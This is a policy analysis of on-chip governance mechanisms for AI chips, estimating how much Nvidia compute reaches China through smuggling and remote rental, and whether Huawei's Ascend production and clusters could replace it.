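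A break matters more if one attack opens every chip. Heim guessed that a way to listen in on iPhones might cost $100 million. If a firmware flaw that opened every AI chip cost the same, a programme with 100,000 chips would pay $1,000 per chip, which is small next to the $25,000 price of an H100. If the attacker instead had to use special equipment to extract a different key from each chip, the total cost would rise with the number of chips. Rohlf argues that a mechanism needs to be at least this hard to defeat, and he expects that to require near-perfect engineering.

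An actor that can easily break the mechanisms on its chips has no reason to switch to uncovered ones, so complete switching is likely only if the mechanisms work well. If they work badly, the actor keeps its chips, and officials may go on counting them as covered.

Heim would rather use the mechanisms for something less demanding than throttling chips in hostile hands. They would let a laboratory or a country prove a claim about its own computing, for example that it has trained nothing above an agreed size, and someone would check, remotely or on site, that they still worked. He also likes the idea of keeping powerful chips in cloud data centres, where customers cannot tamper with the hardware and the provider can cut off their access or reinstall the firmware when the rental ends. Cloud hosting could stop many of the people who would break a mechanism, but it has no effect on a programme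 that owns chips the mechanisms do not cover.

### Leaving can still be costly

The claim that determined actors will switch "completely" can mean that they will use no covered chips or that they will lose nothing by switching. If its premises hold, the selection argument establishes only that they will use no covered chips. Rohlf's claim of "no protection at all" also requires that they lose nothing by switching.

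Suppose a programme plans a training run on 50,000 H100-equivalents for 100 days. A rule that requires operating licences drives it off covered chips entirely, and it can find only 20,000 H100-equivalents elsewhere. Even if the uncovered chips work together just as well, the run now takes 250 days. The programme finishes five months late, even though it has switched completely and no mechanism ever blocks it.

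The word "enough" in premise 4 is ambiguous in the same way. The programme has enough uncovered compute to go ahead, which is sufficient to make leaving worthwhile, but not enough to go ahead on time. Chatham House could be right that export controls alone will not stop China's progress in AI even if the controls delayed every model by a year. A five-month delay would matter far more to a laboratory racing OpenAI than to a programme that can wait.

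Sceptics can fairly reply that the mechanism does not cause the whole delay. Existing export controls already stop a Chinese military programme from buying the best chips legally. Suppose that under those controls alone it could have obtained 25,000 H100-equivalents, 5,000 of them smuggled. Its run would have taken 200 days. The mechanism adds 50 days by removing the smuggled chips, and the older controls cause the other 100 days of delay. In general, a mechanism can deprive an actor only of covered chips that the actor would otherwise have obtained.

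Switching to ungoverned chips will also become easier or harder over time, and it is hard to say which. CSIS reports that the controls have already led China to speed up its efforts to become self-sufficient in chips. If those efforts succeed, switching will be easy, and the United States will have given up lasting leverage for a temporary delay. If frontier training grows faster than Chinese supply, as Harithas expects, switching will become harder for anyone trying to keep up. Either way, Sastry and colleagues expect a growing number of risky capabilities to come within reach of ungoverned compute. They would use the more powerful governed compute to develop defences in the meantime, so a delay has some value even if the actor eventually gains those capabilities.

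At the start of 2026 at least one leading Chinese laboratory was apparently still using American chips. FDD Action (2026), a campaign group that supports location verification, cites a Reuters report of 23 February that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on smuggled Nvidia Blackwells. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which is also campaigning for the Chip Security Act, adds that DeepSeek had tried and failed to train on Huawei chips. Huawei's chips themselves depended partly on the controlled supply chain. FDD Action notes that TSMC was under investigation after some of its advanced chips were found in Huawei's Ascend 910B.

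Both groups have an interest in showing that China depends on American chips, and DeepSeek is an imperfect test. The law did not require its smuggled Blackwells to carry any mechanism, so DeepSeek had none to evade. It is also a commercial company, and a military programme might accept worse chips to gain independence, as Huang suggests. Still, if the reports are right, DeepSeek preferred the risks of smuggling to the Chinese chips it could get. A mechanism that stopped the smuggling would have left it with those chips, which would have hurt its work.

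## How much compute leaks from the covered chips

Location verification can help curb chip smuggling but does not address the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, so its value depends on how much smuggling there is. Nobody knows the total, and the best estimates have error bounds of a factor of two or more in either direction.

### Counting smuggled chips from both ends

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives the most detailed public estimate of how much compute leaks. Its median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3 per cent of the world's AI compute at the time, or roughly as much as xAI had.

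Smugglers have to divert each chip from the legitimate supply chain and then resell it in China. Epoch AI therefore made two estimates of the amount smuggled, one from evidence of diversion and one from evidence of resale.

The diversion model starts with a list of alleged cases from 2024 and 2025, which Epoch AI compiled from indictments and investigative journalism. The cases add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two of them account for nearly nine-tenths of that compute. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers, about 141,000 H100-equivalents. The other involves Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs. Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites, and the missing 50,000 would equal about 111,000 H100s. Most of the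 allegations remain unproven in court, and some of the chips may never have reached China.

Epoch AI discounted the list for false or exaggerated claims, treating the Supermicro total, for instance, as anything from $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion. It then scaled the result up to account for undetected smuggling, on the median assumption that journalists and investigators have found about 25 per cent of the total. Dividing the undiscounted 282,000 by 0.25 would give more than 1.1 million, but the model's median is 530,000, so the discounts must remove roughly half of the alleged compute.

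The detection rate is close to a guess. Epoch AI drew on detection rates for tax evasion (25 per cent) and corporate fraud (33 per cent), and reasoned that catching one smuggler often exposes his earlier shipments. Its range is 10 to 80 per cent, though a footnote gives the upper end as 60 per cent. If the discounted cases come to about 130,000 H100-equivalents, a 10 per cent detection rate implies that 1.3 million were smuggled, and 80 per cent implies about 160,000.

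The resale model multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each sells. Reporters found 70 to 100 dealers in 2024. Epoch AI assumed 38 to 150 for that year and 20 to 200 for 2025, for which it had less reporting. It assumed each dealer sells about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. It allowed for bigger dealers between April and July 2025, when the US government blocked sales of the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia designed for China, and demand for smuggled chips rose. One dealer reportedly sold nearly $400 million worth in those months. Epoch AI then added about a fifth for chips that never pass through a dealer. The result was 700,000 H100-equivalents, with an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

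Epoch AI combined the models by averaging random draws from each, with more weight on diversion. Both distributions have long upper tails, so averaging them raises the median. Averaging also narrows the interval, and the combined lower bound of 290,000 is higher than that of either model (180,000 for diversion). The narrower interval would be justified if the two models' errors were independent, but several cases appear on both lists, so a false report could distort both. The published interval is therefore probably somewhat too narrow.

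### Other estimates and the Malaysian trade gap

Two earlier estimates were lower. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) gave a median of about 140,000 chips for 2024 alone, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, added a simulation of 2025 to the CNAS figure and put the total at 452,000 H100-equivalents, with an interval from about 194,000 to 1.3 million.

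| Median estimate, in H100-equivalents | 2024 | 2025 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, as Epoch AI converts it | 103,000 | – | – |
| ChinaTalk | 140,000 | 312,000 | 452,000 |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 | 480,000 | 663,000 |

The first two figures for 2024 differ because ChinaTalk counted every chip in the CNAS estimate as one H100, although about a third of them were probably older and weaker. For 2025, Epoch AI's estimate of the number of smuggled chips is about 30 per cent higher than ChinaTalk's, but its estimate of their compute is more than 50 per cent higher because Epoch AI assumes that more of the chips were Blackwells.

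All three intervals overlap substantially, but this is limited evidence that they are accurate, because Epoch AI's resale model also takes its structure and several of its inputs from CNAS. The estimates are sensitive to single cases too. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 was 240,000 before the Supermicro allegations, which alone raised it by 30 per cent.

Customs records are a more independent check. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz compared what China and Malaysia reported about their server trade in 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the price per H100-equivalent in the Supermicro case, about $18,000, the missing $3.2 billion would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. It would buy half as many if the Chinese figures reflect black-market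 prices, which can be twice as high.

A gap like this can have innocent causes. Customs offices often record imports by where they were made but exports by where they are going next, so a server that passes through a third country can appear in one country's records but not the other's. The records also don't show which servers held restricted chips. Still, the gap is about as large as we would expect for one important route if the true total is in the hundreds of thousands.

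Seizures are tiny compared with the gap. The shipment reported in Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) was worth less than half of one per cent of it. Smuggling has also continued after the period these estimates cover. In *Covert Compute*, a study for the investigative non-profit C4ADS, Kondi (2026) concluded from Chinese government records, trade data and company records that restricted Nvidia chips were still reaching China in September 2026.

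The estimates count only chips that go to China, but chips also go elsewhere. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 AI chips, worth $300 million, went to Russia over six months.

### What location checks would catch

*Tracking AI Chips*, a 2026 report by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), is the fullest comparison of ways to find diverted chips. Feldgoise explained the findings to Tavenner (2026) in *Should We Track AI Chips?* The report compares methods by whether they are verifiable (an outsider can confirm the result), accurate (the result is precise enough to be useful), secure (a cheat cannot fake it) and repeatable.

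CSET looked at five categories of method:

- physical inspections, in which someone visits the site;
- mail-in inspections;
- video inspections;
- inventory management tools;
- geolocation mechanisms, which use satellites, the layout of the network or signal timing.

Only physical inspections and signal timing met all four criteria. The other methods were not secure enough, and some were also inaccurate or hard to verify. CSET recommends that the Bureau of Industry and Security at first accept any method that meets all four. The June text of the Chip Security Act is more lenient because it would let Commerce accept some companies' own statements that all their chips are accounted for.

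To choose between the two remaining methods, physical inspections and signal timing, CSET simulated more than 10 million scenarios and estimated each method's cost and how many diverted chips it would find. Physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than signal timing in any scenario. The scenarios all come from one model, so running many of them does not test whether the model is right. But the result held across a wide range of assumptions, so it does not depend on one doubtful input.

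The likely reason is that inspection costs grow with every visit. An inspector has to travel, and a visit covers one site on one day. If 500 foreign sites hold covered chips and each visit costs $20,000, visiting every site once a year costs $10 million and leaves each site unwatched for the other 364 days. Signal timing needs software and landmark servers at the start, but after that a daily check of another thousand chips costs almost nothing. Inspectors are still useful for finding out why a chip has stopped replying, and CSET would keep them mainly for that.

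Feldgoise also says that signal timing has "serious limitations". One known limitation is that smugglers might extract the chip's key. Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* proposes recognising each GPU by its hardware characteristics instead. Their prototype re-identified GPUs with up to 100 per cent accuracy in small tests, but enforcing an export rule would require telling millions of chips apart, which is much harder.

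The Bureau of Industry and Security also has too few staff to follow up failed checks. CNAS calculated that the probable profits from three reported smuggling cases were more than double the bureau's annual budget for export enforcement. According to the Supermicro indictment, $510 million worth of servers reached China in April and May 2025 alone. A two-month delay in acting on the first failed checks could have let that much hardware through.

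Feldgoise expects location checks to deter some smuggling but calls the amount "unknowable". The known cases give some reason for optimism because most of the alleged compute went through two very large operations that ordered repeatedly. Suppose a company plans to divert an equal batch of chips every quarter for two years. If location checks expose the first batch and officials cut the company off before the third, they prevent three-quarters of the diversion. The actual reduction would be smaller because the people behind the company can start another one.

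It would be smaller still if small dealers handle much of the trade. Large cases are easier for prosecutors and journalists to find, so the list of known cases may exaggerate their share of the trade. Many of the Chinese sellers whom reporters found in 2024 had only dozens of chips. Some of those chips may have come from the large schemes, but Epoch AI could not tell how many.

Location checks would reduce uncertainty about how many chips are smuggled, even if they prevented no smuggling. The largest unknown in Epoch AI's diversion model is the share of smuggling that goes unnoticed. With working checks on every exported chip, officials could count the chips that stopped responding or failed a check, and investigate why. They would also have found out quickly whether Megaspeed's 50,000 chips had really gone missing. CNAS recommended location verification partly for this reason.

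### A ceiling of about one-third

Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025. China had about 1.2 million more that it had bought legally or made itself. Smuggled chips were therefore about a third of the compute in the country, so even a mechanism that stopped all diversion could have removed no more than that. With the remaining two-thirds, a large training run would have taken about 50% longer.

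The ceiling depends on the estimate of how much compute was smuggled. It falls to about a fifth with an estimate of 290,000 H100-equivalents and rises to 57 per cent with 1.6 million. Using ChinaTalk's figures, it is a quarter.

A real mechanism would remove much less compute than the ceiling. If location checks had halved diversion, they would have removed a sixth of the compute in China. Some buyers would have made up part of that loss with Chinese chips, or with more H20s while those were legal. A rule that starts now also cannot affect the chips that smugglers have already delivered. For new chips, operating licences that smugglers could not break would come closer to the ceiling.

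One-third is also an average for the whole country. The ceiling for one determined actor can be anywhere from zero to 100 per cent, depending on where it gets its chips. A laboratory that uses only Huawei chips would have lost nothing. DeepSeek might have lost most of the compute it needed for its latest model, if it did train that model on smuggled Blackwells.

Smuggled chips that make up a third of the compute may do less than a third of the work. ChinaTalk questions how useful they are in large clusters, because Nvidia would not service them, though Chinese engineers may be able to repair them themselves.

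### Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad

All these figures leave out remote use, which location checks cannot detect and which is probably larger than smuggling.

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies could use about 1.03 million H100-equivalents this way (range 600,000 to 1.8 million). It added up the clusters that providers have built for Chinese customers, chiefly one that Oracle runs for ByteDance in Johor, Malaysia, and allowed for unreported deals. The newsletter asked the four largest American cloud providers what share of their compute serves Chinese companies, and none would answer.

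*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) gives wider bounds. The lower bound, 670,000 H100-equivalents, comes from reported deals. The upper bound, about 9 million, is what remains of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the main American chip designers after subtracting those in China, those owned by companies that do not rent out compute, and those used by the leading American laboratories. Chinese companies could have rented all of the remainder only if no other customers had rented any, and King thinks the true figure is probably near the lower bound.

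Adding ChinaTalk's estimates for the other sources gives a total of about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. A companion ChinaTalk article estimated the total from the compute Chinese AI models need and reached almost the same figure, although its author admits to a good deal of guesswork.

| Source of China's compute | H100-equivalents | Share | What could restrict new compute of this kind |
|---|---|---|---|
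| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 36% | Customer checks, or operating licences tied to the customer |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 32% | No mechanism on American chips |
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 16% | Operating licences |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 16% | Location checks or operating licences |

When rented compute is counted, stopping diversion could remove at most 16 per cent of the total, rather than a third. With Epoch AI's higher figure for smuggling, the maximum is about 22 per cent.

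Chinese companies seem able to use the rented chips for large training runs. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their latest language models in data centres in Southeast Asia. ChinaTalk argues that companies probably cannot do this because signals take too long to travel, but that seems wrong for a single large cluster. The chips in a training run exchange data constantly, but they can all be in the same building in Johor while the engineers send instructions from Beijing. Delay would be a serious obstacle only if a company spread one run over many distant sites.

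A single contract can provide a lot of compute. In December 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment, Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s. The deal was lawful at the time, but at 2.5 H100-equivalents per B200, it covered 37,500 H100-equivalents, about 50 times the amount above which the Commerce Department's November 2026 rule requires a licence.

Before that rule, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast that China's remote use of rented chips would grow from about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian trade-press report. That would be nearly a third of the 8.8 million H100-equivalents China would then have from all sources.

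Stanciuc's *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (2026) reported that in August 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security was still working out how Chinese companies rented Nvidia chips. The bureau's November rule now requires data centres and chip exporters to investigate their customers, including any indirect Chinese ownership. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that exporters also need new licences to sell advanced AI chips to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Commerce Department sees a higher risk of diversion.

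A shell company can pass these checks because they are checks on paperwork. Operating licences tied to the customer could strengthen them somewhat, but the authority would still have to find out who the customer was, because neither a licence nor attestation can show who has rented a chip.

The rule does have one advantage over any attempt to stop smuggling. Rented chips stay with a provider that can end a customer's access in minutes and usually wants to keep buying from Nvidia. Nvidia has used that leverage to tell overseas cloud partners that 51 per cent of their business must be non-Chinese, according to Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*. A partner that meets the quota can still rent almost half its chips to Chinese companies.

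Chinese companies evidently expected the restrictions to hurt them. A few days before the rule came out, they were hurrying to rent Nvidia capacity abroad, according to three people quoted in AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026). Much of the capacity in Southeast Asia is already under contract to Chinese customers for five to seven years, so much of the rule's effect depends on how Commerce treats existing agreements. AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that the British company Nscale will give Tencent access to 6,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips in Indonesia.

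If Commerce cuts off most rentals, some of the demand will probably move to smugglers. Downing reported in November that the black-market price of a B300 rack had already surged to $2.8 million. Higher prices would make smuggling more profitable, so there would be more diversion for location checks to catch than the 2025 estimates suggest.

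## Whether Chinese chips can replace the covered ones

A Chinese laboratory that can no longer smuggle or rent Nvidia chips has to train on uncovered ones, and the new ones are mostly Huawei's. The claim that determined actors will switch entirely to uncovered chips therefore depends on how many of these chips exist. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies had access to about 1.5 million H100-equivalents of smuggled and rented compute. Chinese chips would have to replace roughly that much if governments stopped both smuggling and renting.

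### What Huawei makes in a year

*How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026), a summary of a longer Epoch AI report, estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia roughly 6 million. Huawei's flagship, the Ascend 950, has about a seventh of the throughput of Nvidia's B300 and half that of the H100. Together, these gaps mean Huawei will produce roughly a twenty-fifth as much compute as Nvidia.

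The two single-chip comparisons use different number formats. The B300 can do 13.5 quadrillion operations a second on 4-bit numbers, almost seven times the Ascend 950's 2 quadrillion. The H100 cannot calculate with 4-bit numbers, so its comparison with the Ascend uses 8-bit numbers, on which the H100 can do nearly 2 quadrillion operations a second and the Ascend 1 quadrillion. On 8-bit numbers, a B300 is about as fast as 2.5 H100s or five Ascend 950s.

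If each of the 1.5 million chips counts as half an H100, the total is 750,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates 880,000 because Huawei still makes the older Ascend 910C, which counts as 0.76 of an H100. The full report breaks production down by the memory each chip uses, and the last column here applies those two conversion rates.

| Chip | Number in 2026 | Source of memory | H100-equivalents |
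|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower, ordinary memory, probably Chinese | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign stockpile and smuggling | 330,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory | 40,000 |

Nvidia's chips total 23 million H100-equivalents, so Huawei's output is a little under 4 per cent of Nvidia's, or at most 6 per cent at the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals. Making up the shortfall of 1.5 million H100-equivalents would take Huawei's entire production for about 20 months, leaving nothing for its existing customers.

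Other Chinese designers would add somewhat to Huawei's output. Epoch AI puts Huawei's share of Chinese AI compute production at 80 per cent, which would bring the national total for 2026 to 1.1 million H100-equivalents. An older estimate from the brokerage Bernstein, that the other designers together make half as much as Huawei, would bring it to 1.3 million. Chips from different makers don't work well together in one large training run because they use different software and number formats, as Cunningham (2026) points out in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*. But the other designers' chips can take over lighter work and free Huawei's Ascends for training.

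A lower figure for Huawei often comes up in Washington. In *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), the Institute for Progress (IFP) forecast that Huawei would make only 1 to 2 per cent as much AI compute as the United States in 2026. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, repeated the figure to a Senate committee in June, in testimony published as *AI and the American Dream* (2026). The US total includes every American-designed AI chip, including Google's, Amazon's and AMD's, and IFP put it at the equivalent of 6.89 million Nvidia B300s. It put Huawei's output at the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000. That would be 1.4 to 3.7 per cent of IFP's figure for Nvidia alone, which was 4.34 million.

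The two estimates also use different figures for Huawei's output. IFP took its upper figure from Bloomberg's reporting on Huawei's production plans, carried in Gulf News as *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* (2025). Huawei then hoped to make up to 1.6 million dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing. A 910C holds two, so that would be 800,000 chips, or about 600,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's figure, a year later, is almost 50 per cent higher. If Nvidia makes 63 per cent of American AI compute, as IFP assumed, Epoch AI's numbers imply that Huawei's output is about 2.4 per cent of the American total. The two estimates are therefore closer than they look, but Huawei has done better than IFP expected.

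### Why the gap should last until 2030

Memory is the tightest limit at present. AI chips normally use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory dies that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Chinese firms bought more than 10 million foreign stacks before American controls on HBM took effect at the end of 2024, and Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026. Huawei will then depend on smugglers and Chinese manufacturers, chiefly CXMT, which is only beginning to produce HBM in quantity. Analysts expect CXMT to increase its HBM capacity from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028. Epoch AI estimates that even with that growth, Chinese HBM would support Huawei chips equivalent to only about 1 million H100s in 2028, around 1 per cent of Nvidia's output.

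That 1 per cent understates what China can make unaided, because it leaves out chips with ordinary memory, which are half of the chips Huawei is making in 2026. Adding Huawei's ordinary-memory chip, the 950PR, to the 950DTs with Chinese HBM gives about 500,000 H100-equivalents this year, or 2 per cent of Nvidia's output. Huawei's published plans to 2029 include no further chips with ordinary memory, but that could change if HBM stays scarce.

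More memory will also help Huawei less over time, because Nvidia's lead in compute per gigabyte is growing. In 2026 Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese makers can supply to Huawei, and its chips deliver 2.7 times as much compute per gigabyte, so its total compute is nearly 200 times what Huawei can produce with that supply. Epoch AI expects the memory gap to fall to 11 times by 2028 and the gap in compute per gigabyte to grow to 9 times, which would still leave Nvidia about 100 times ahead. Even if Huawei spent more than $40 billion to smuggle in ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese makers could supply, its output would reach only 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

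The growing gap in compute per gigabyte comes from how the processors are made. The finest circuits require ASML's extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which China cannot buy and probably will not be able to build before 2030. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, uses older machines instead, exposing the same layer several times. It can fit about 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, while TSMC's process for Nvidia's next-generation Rubin chips fits 224 million. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep this twofold lead throughout the decade.

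Making enough processors is less of a problem. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, forecast that SMIC's capacity to make them would stop being the bottleneck. Tom's Hardware reports that SMIC aims to increase advanced production fivefold over two years, to 100,000 wafers a month.

Huawei could make up for its lower transistor density with larger dies, but larger dies are more likely to contain a defect. Epoch AI calculates that if 70 per cent of dies the size of Huawei's phone processor (137 square millimetres) work, only 12 per cent of 800-square-millimetre dies would work at the same defect density. For the Ascend 950, Huawei instead shrank each of the two dies from about 665 to 400 square millimetres, probably to get more working chips from each wafer. It can also put more dies in one package, but each added die is another chance of failure, and TSMC is enlarging Nvidia's packages as well.

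Huawei's long-term plan is to stack processors on top of each other. Its technique, LogicFolding, splits the circuits between two layers, which packs more transistors into the same area and shortens some connections. Both layers have to work, so defects ruin a larger share of stacks than of single dies. In the example above, about half of the stacks made from phone-sized dies would work, but only about 1 per cent of those made from 800-square-millimetre dies. Large stacks are also hard to cool. Huawei is therefore starting with phones and does not plan a stacked Ascend until 2030. Nvidia's Feynman generation, due in 2028, will reportedly stack denser dies than Huawei's.

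These forecasts could change, since Huawei has already sped up its plans once. In its full report, Epoch AI expects the gap between single chips to widen to about 17.5 times in 2027, apparently comparing Nvidia's Rubin with Huawei's Ascend 950. But Huawei now says it will launch a successor, the 960DT, in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). If the new chips are twice as fast as the 950, as the roadmap in the full report indicates, the gap would be closer to nine times. Somala and Bye, writing after Huawei's announcement, cite a target of seven times the performance over two generations, which would bring Huawei to about the level of the B300, Nvidia's flagship in 2025. They still expect Huawei to be around four years behind in 2030.

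Even four years behind, China could have enough compute for some purposes. In Epoch AI's most optimistic case, Chinese memory production grows 18-fold between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030, and Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That is at most 18 per cent of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028, but it is also most of the AI compute that existed worldwide at the end of 2025. No governance mechanism on American chips would cover any of it. Whether that case comes true depends largely on controls on memory and chipmaking machines, so a rule for covered chips can be only as effective as those controls.

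### Clusters of Chinese chips

Training a large model also requires the chips to be in one place. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), Cottier and Bye studied one of the largest Chinese sites, a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. They counted the cooling units in satellite images, worked out how much heat the units could remove, and used that to estimate how much power the computers inside could use. They then combined this with estimates of which chips Huawei had available as each building opened.

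Cottier and Bye estimated that Huawei's Horinger cluster had about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs in operation. Together these equal about 81,000 H100s, with a 90 per cent interval from 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7 per cent of the compute at Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, which is the largest in the world. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects growth to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028. Cottier and Bye searched widely for Chinese rivals and found only two that were likely to match Horinger or slightly exceed it. Their search of known sites could have missed a cluster that China had deliberately hidden, but Horinger has about 11 per cent of all the 910Cs Huawei had sold, so there are too few chips for many hidden clusters of that size.

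DeepSeek may build the next big cluster. It plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs at a site in Inner Mongolia, according to unnamed sources who spoke to Bloomberg, cited by TechNode (2026). On paper that is 80,000 H100-equivalents, about the same as Horinger. The order equals half the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, so the schedule depends on Huawei's production. DeepSeek has not confirmed the plan, and the site may not begin partial operation until late 2027 or early 2028, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*.

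The reports say that DeepSeek wants these chips for inference, which means running finished models for users, and has no current plans to train on them. This fits what the chips do well. Inference often depends on how fast a chip can read its memory, and there the 950DT has half the speed of a B300 at perhaps half the price. Training depends more on raw computation, and per dollar of purchase price the B300 delivers about 3.4 times as much of that. (Huawei's chip has no authoritative price yet, so Epoch AI assumed $20,000.)

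Because the chips in a training run constantly exchange data, one slow or broken machine can also delay the rest. Huawei tries to compensate for weak chips by connecting more of them, up to 8,192 in a single system, but data crossing the whole system must pass through shared links that can become congested. Cunningham estimates that Nvidia's GB300, a version of the B300, does the work of about three Ascend 950DTs in inference but eight to ten in training. If a B300 is also worth 2.5 H100s in training, a 950DT is worth about a quarter to a third of an H100 there, rather than the half that its specifications suggest.

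### Models trained without Nvidia

Chinese chip designers already have most of the legal market at home. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Huawei expected $12 billion of AI chip revenue for the year and that Nvidia's share in China had fallen to zero, partly because Beijing discourages purchases of its chips. Training has been much slower to move to Chinese chips. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) found that Chinese developers trained their models overwhelmingly on American chips. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, it could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers.

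By the summer of 2026, at least one company had apparently replaced the covered chips with Chinese ones. Meituan, best known for food delivery, announced that it had trained LongCat-2.0, a language model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on more than 50,000 Chinese chips. *Meituan's LongCat-2.0 Was Trained Entirely on Chinese Chips* (Park, 2026) identifies them as Huawei Ascends. Cunningham reaches a similar answer by elimination. Meituan said that each chip had less than 80 gigabytes of memory, which rules out the 910C and the 950 and leaves the older 910B or something comparable.

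Cunningham tested whether the claim was physically plausible. LongCat uses only about 48 billion of its parameters for each token, or piece of text, and Meituan trained it on 35 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token, or about 10²⁵ in total. 50,000 chips like the 910B, running at 30 per cent of their theoretical speed and losing some time to failures, would need about 33 days. Meituan has not published how long training took or how often chips failed, so outsiders cannot tell how efficient the run was. LongCat scores near Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite on benchmarks, well below the leading models.

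LongCat is the sceptics' best evidence, and it makes their case considerably stronger than the failed R2 run suggested. But the chips it was trained on may have been Chinese only in design. IFP noted in October 2025 that every known teardown of a Huawei AI chip had found processor dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea, and Huawei had obtained 2.9 million dies from TSMC through 2024 by evading American controls. LongCat therefore shows that Chinese engineers can train a large model on Ascend-class hardware, but not that Chinese factories can keep supplying it.

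Other examples are smaller or less complete. In January Z.ai released GLM-Image, reportedly the first leading multimodal model trained entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips (eWEEK, *China's Z.ai Debuts First Major Model Trained Fully on Huawei's AI Chip*, 2026). DeepSeek launched its V4 model in April with "full support" from Huawei's chips (Gordon, *DeepSeek unveils its newest model at rock-bottom prices*, 2026), but support for running a model is little evidence of how DeepSeek trained it.

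A Huawei-led team later said it had post-trained the larger version, V4-Pro, on 910Cs. Post-training adjusts a model's behaviour after pre-training has built its basic abilities. Pre-training takes more computing power and costs more, as Tom's Hardware points out. Cunningham thinks DeepSeek and Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, still seem to reserve Nvidia hardware for their most important runs.

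Chinese companies may be choosing Nvidia's chips because they are better, rather than because Huawei's cannot do the work. Epoch AI argued in an earlier article that Chinese developers would keep choosing Western chips for training while they could get them, and would train on Chinese ones at extra cost when they could not. Their current choices, made while smuggled and rented Nvidia chips are still available, are therefore weak evidence of what they would do if a mechanism closed those routes.

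Cunningham's estimate for Kimi K3, which some Western commentators rank with frontier models, gives an idea of how much longer training takes on Chinese chips. If Moonshot used as much text as Meituan did, pre-training K3 took about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations. A cluster of 50,000 Ascend 950DTs could do that in about 49 days, or anywhere from 33 to 146 depending on efficiency and breakdowns. The same number of GB300s would need about five days. Cunningham finds the 910C roughly as good as the 950DT for training, so the 105,000 at Horinger, which have 7 per cent of Colossus 2's compute, could finish in a little over three weeks if they were all free and worked together equally well.

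### The imports that did not arrive

In late 2025 and early 2026, many forecasts of China's compute depended on Nvidia's H200, which the Trump administration had just agreed to let China buy. The Council on Foreign Relations warned that three million H200s would give China more compute than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. One forecaster expected legal H200s to supply about 60 per cent of the compute China acquired in 2026 and Huawei's chips only a quarter, with smuggling and illicit foreign production supplying the rest.

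Feith said that China had received no H200s by April, and he suspected that Beijing's resistance was part of the reason. But Huawei did better than that forecast. Its predicted quarter of the total was equivalent to 80,000 B300s, or at most about 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI now expects 880,000. On paper, the extra Huawei chips make up for most, and perhaps all, of the missing H200s.

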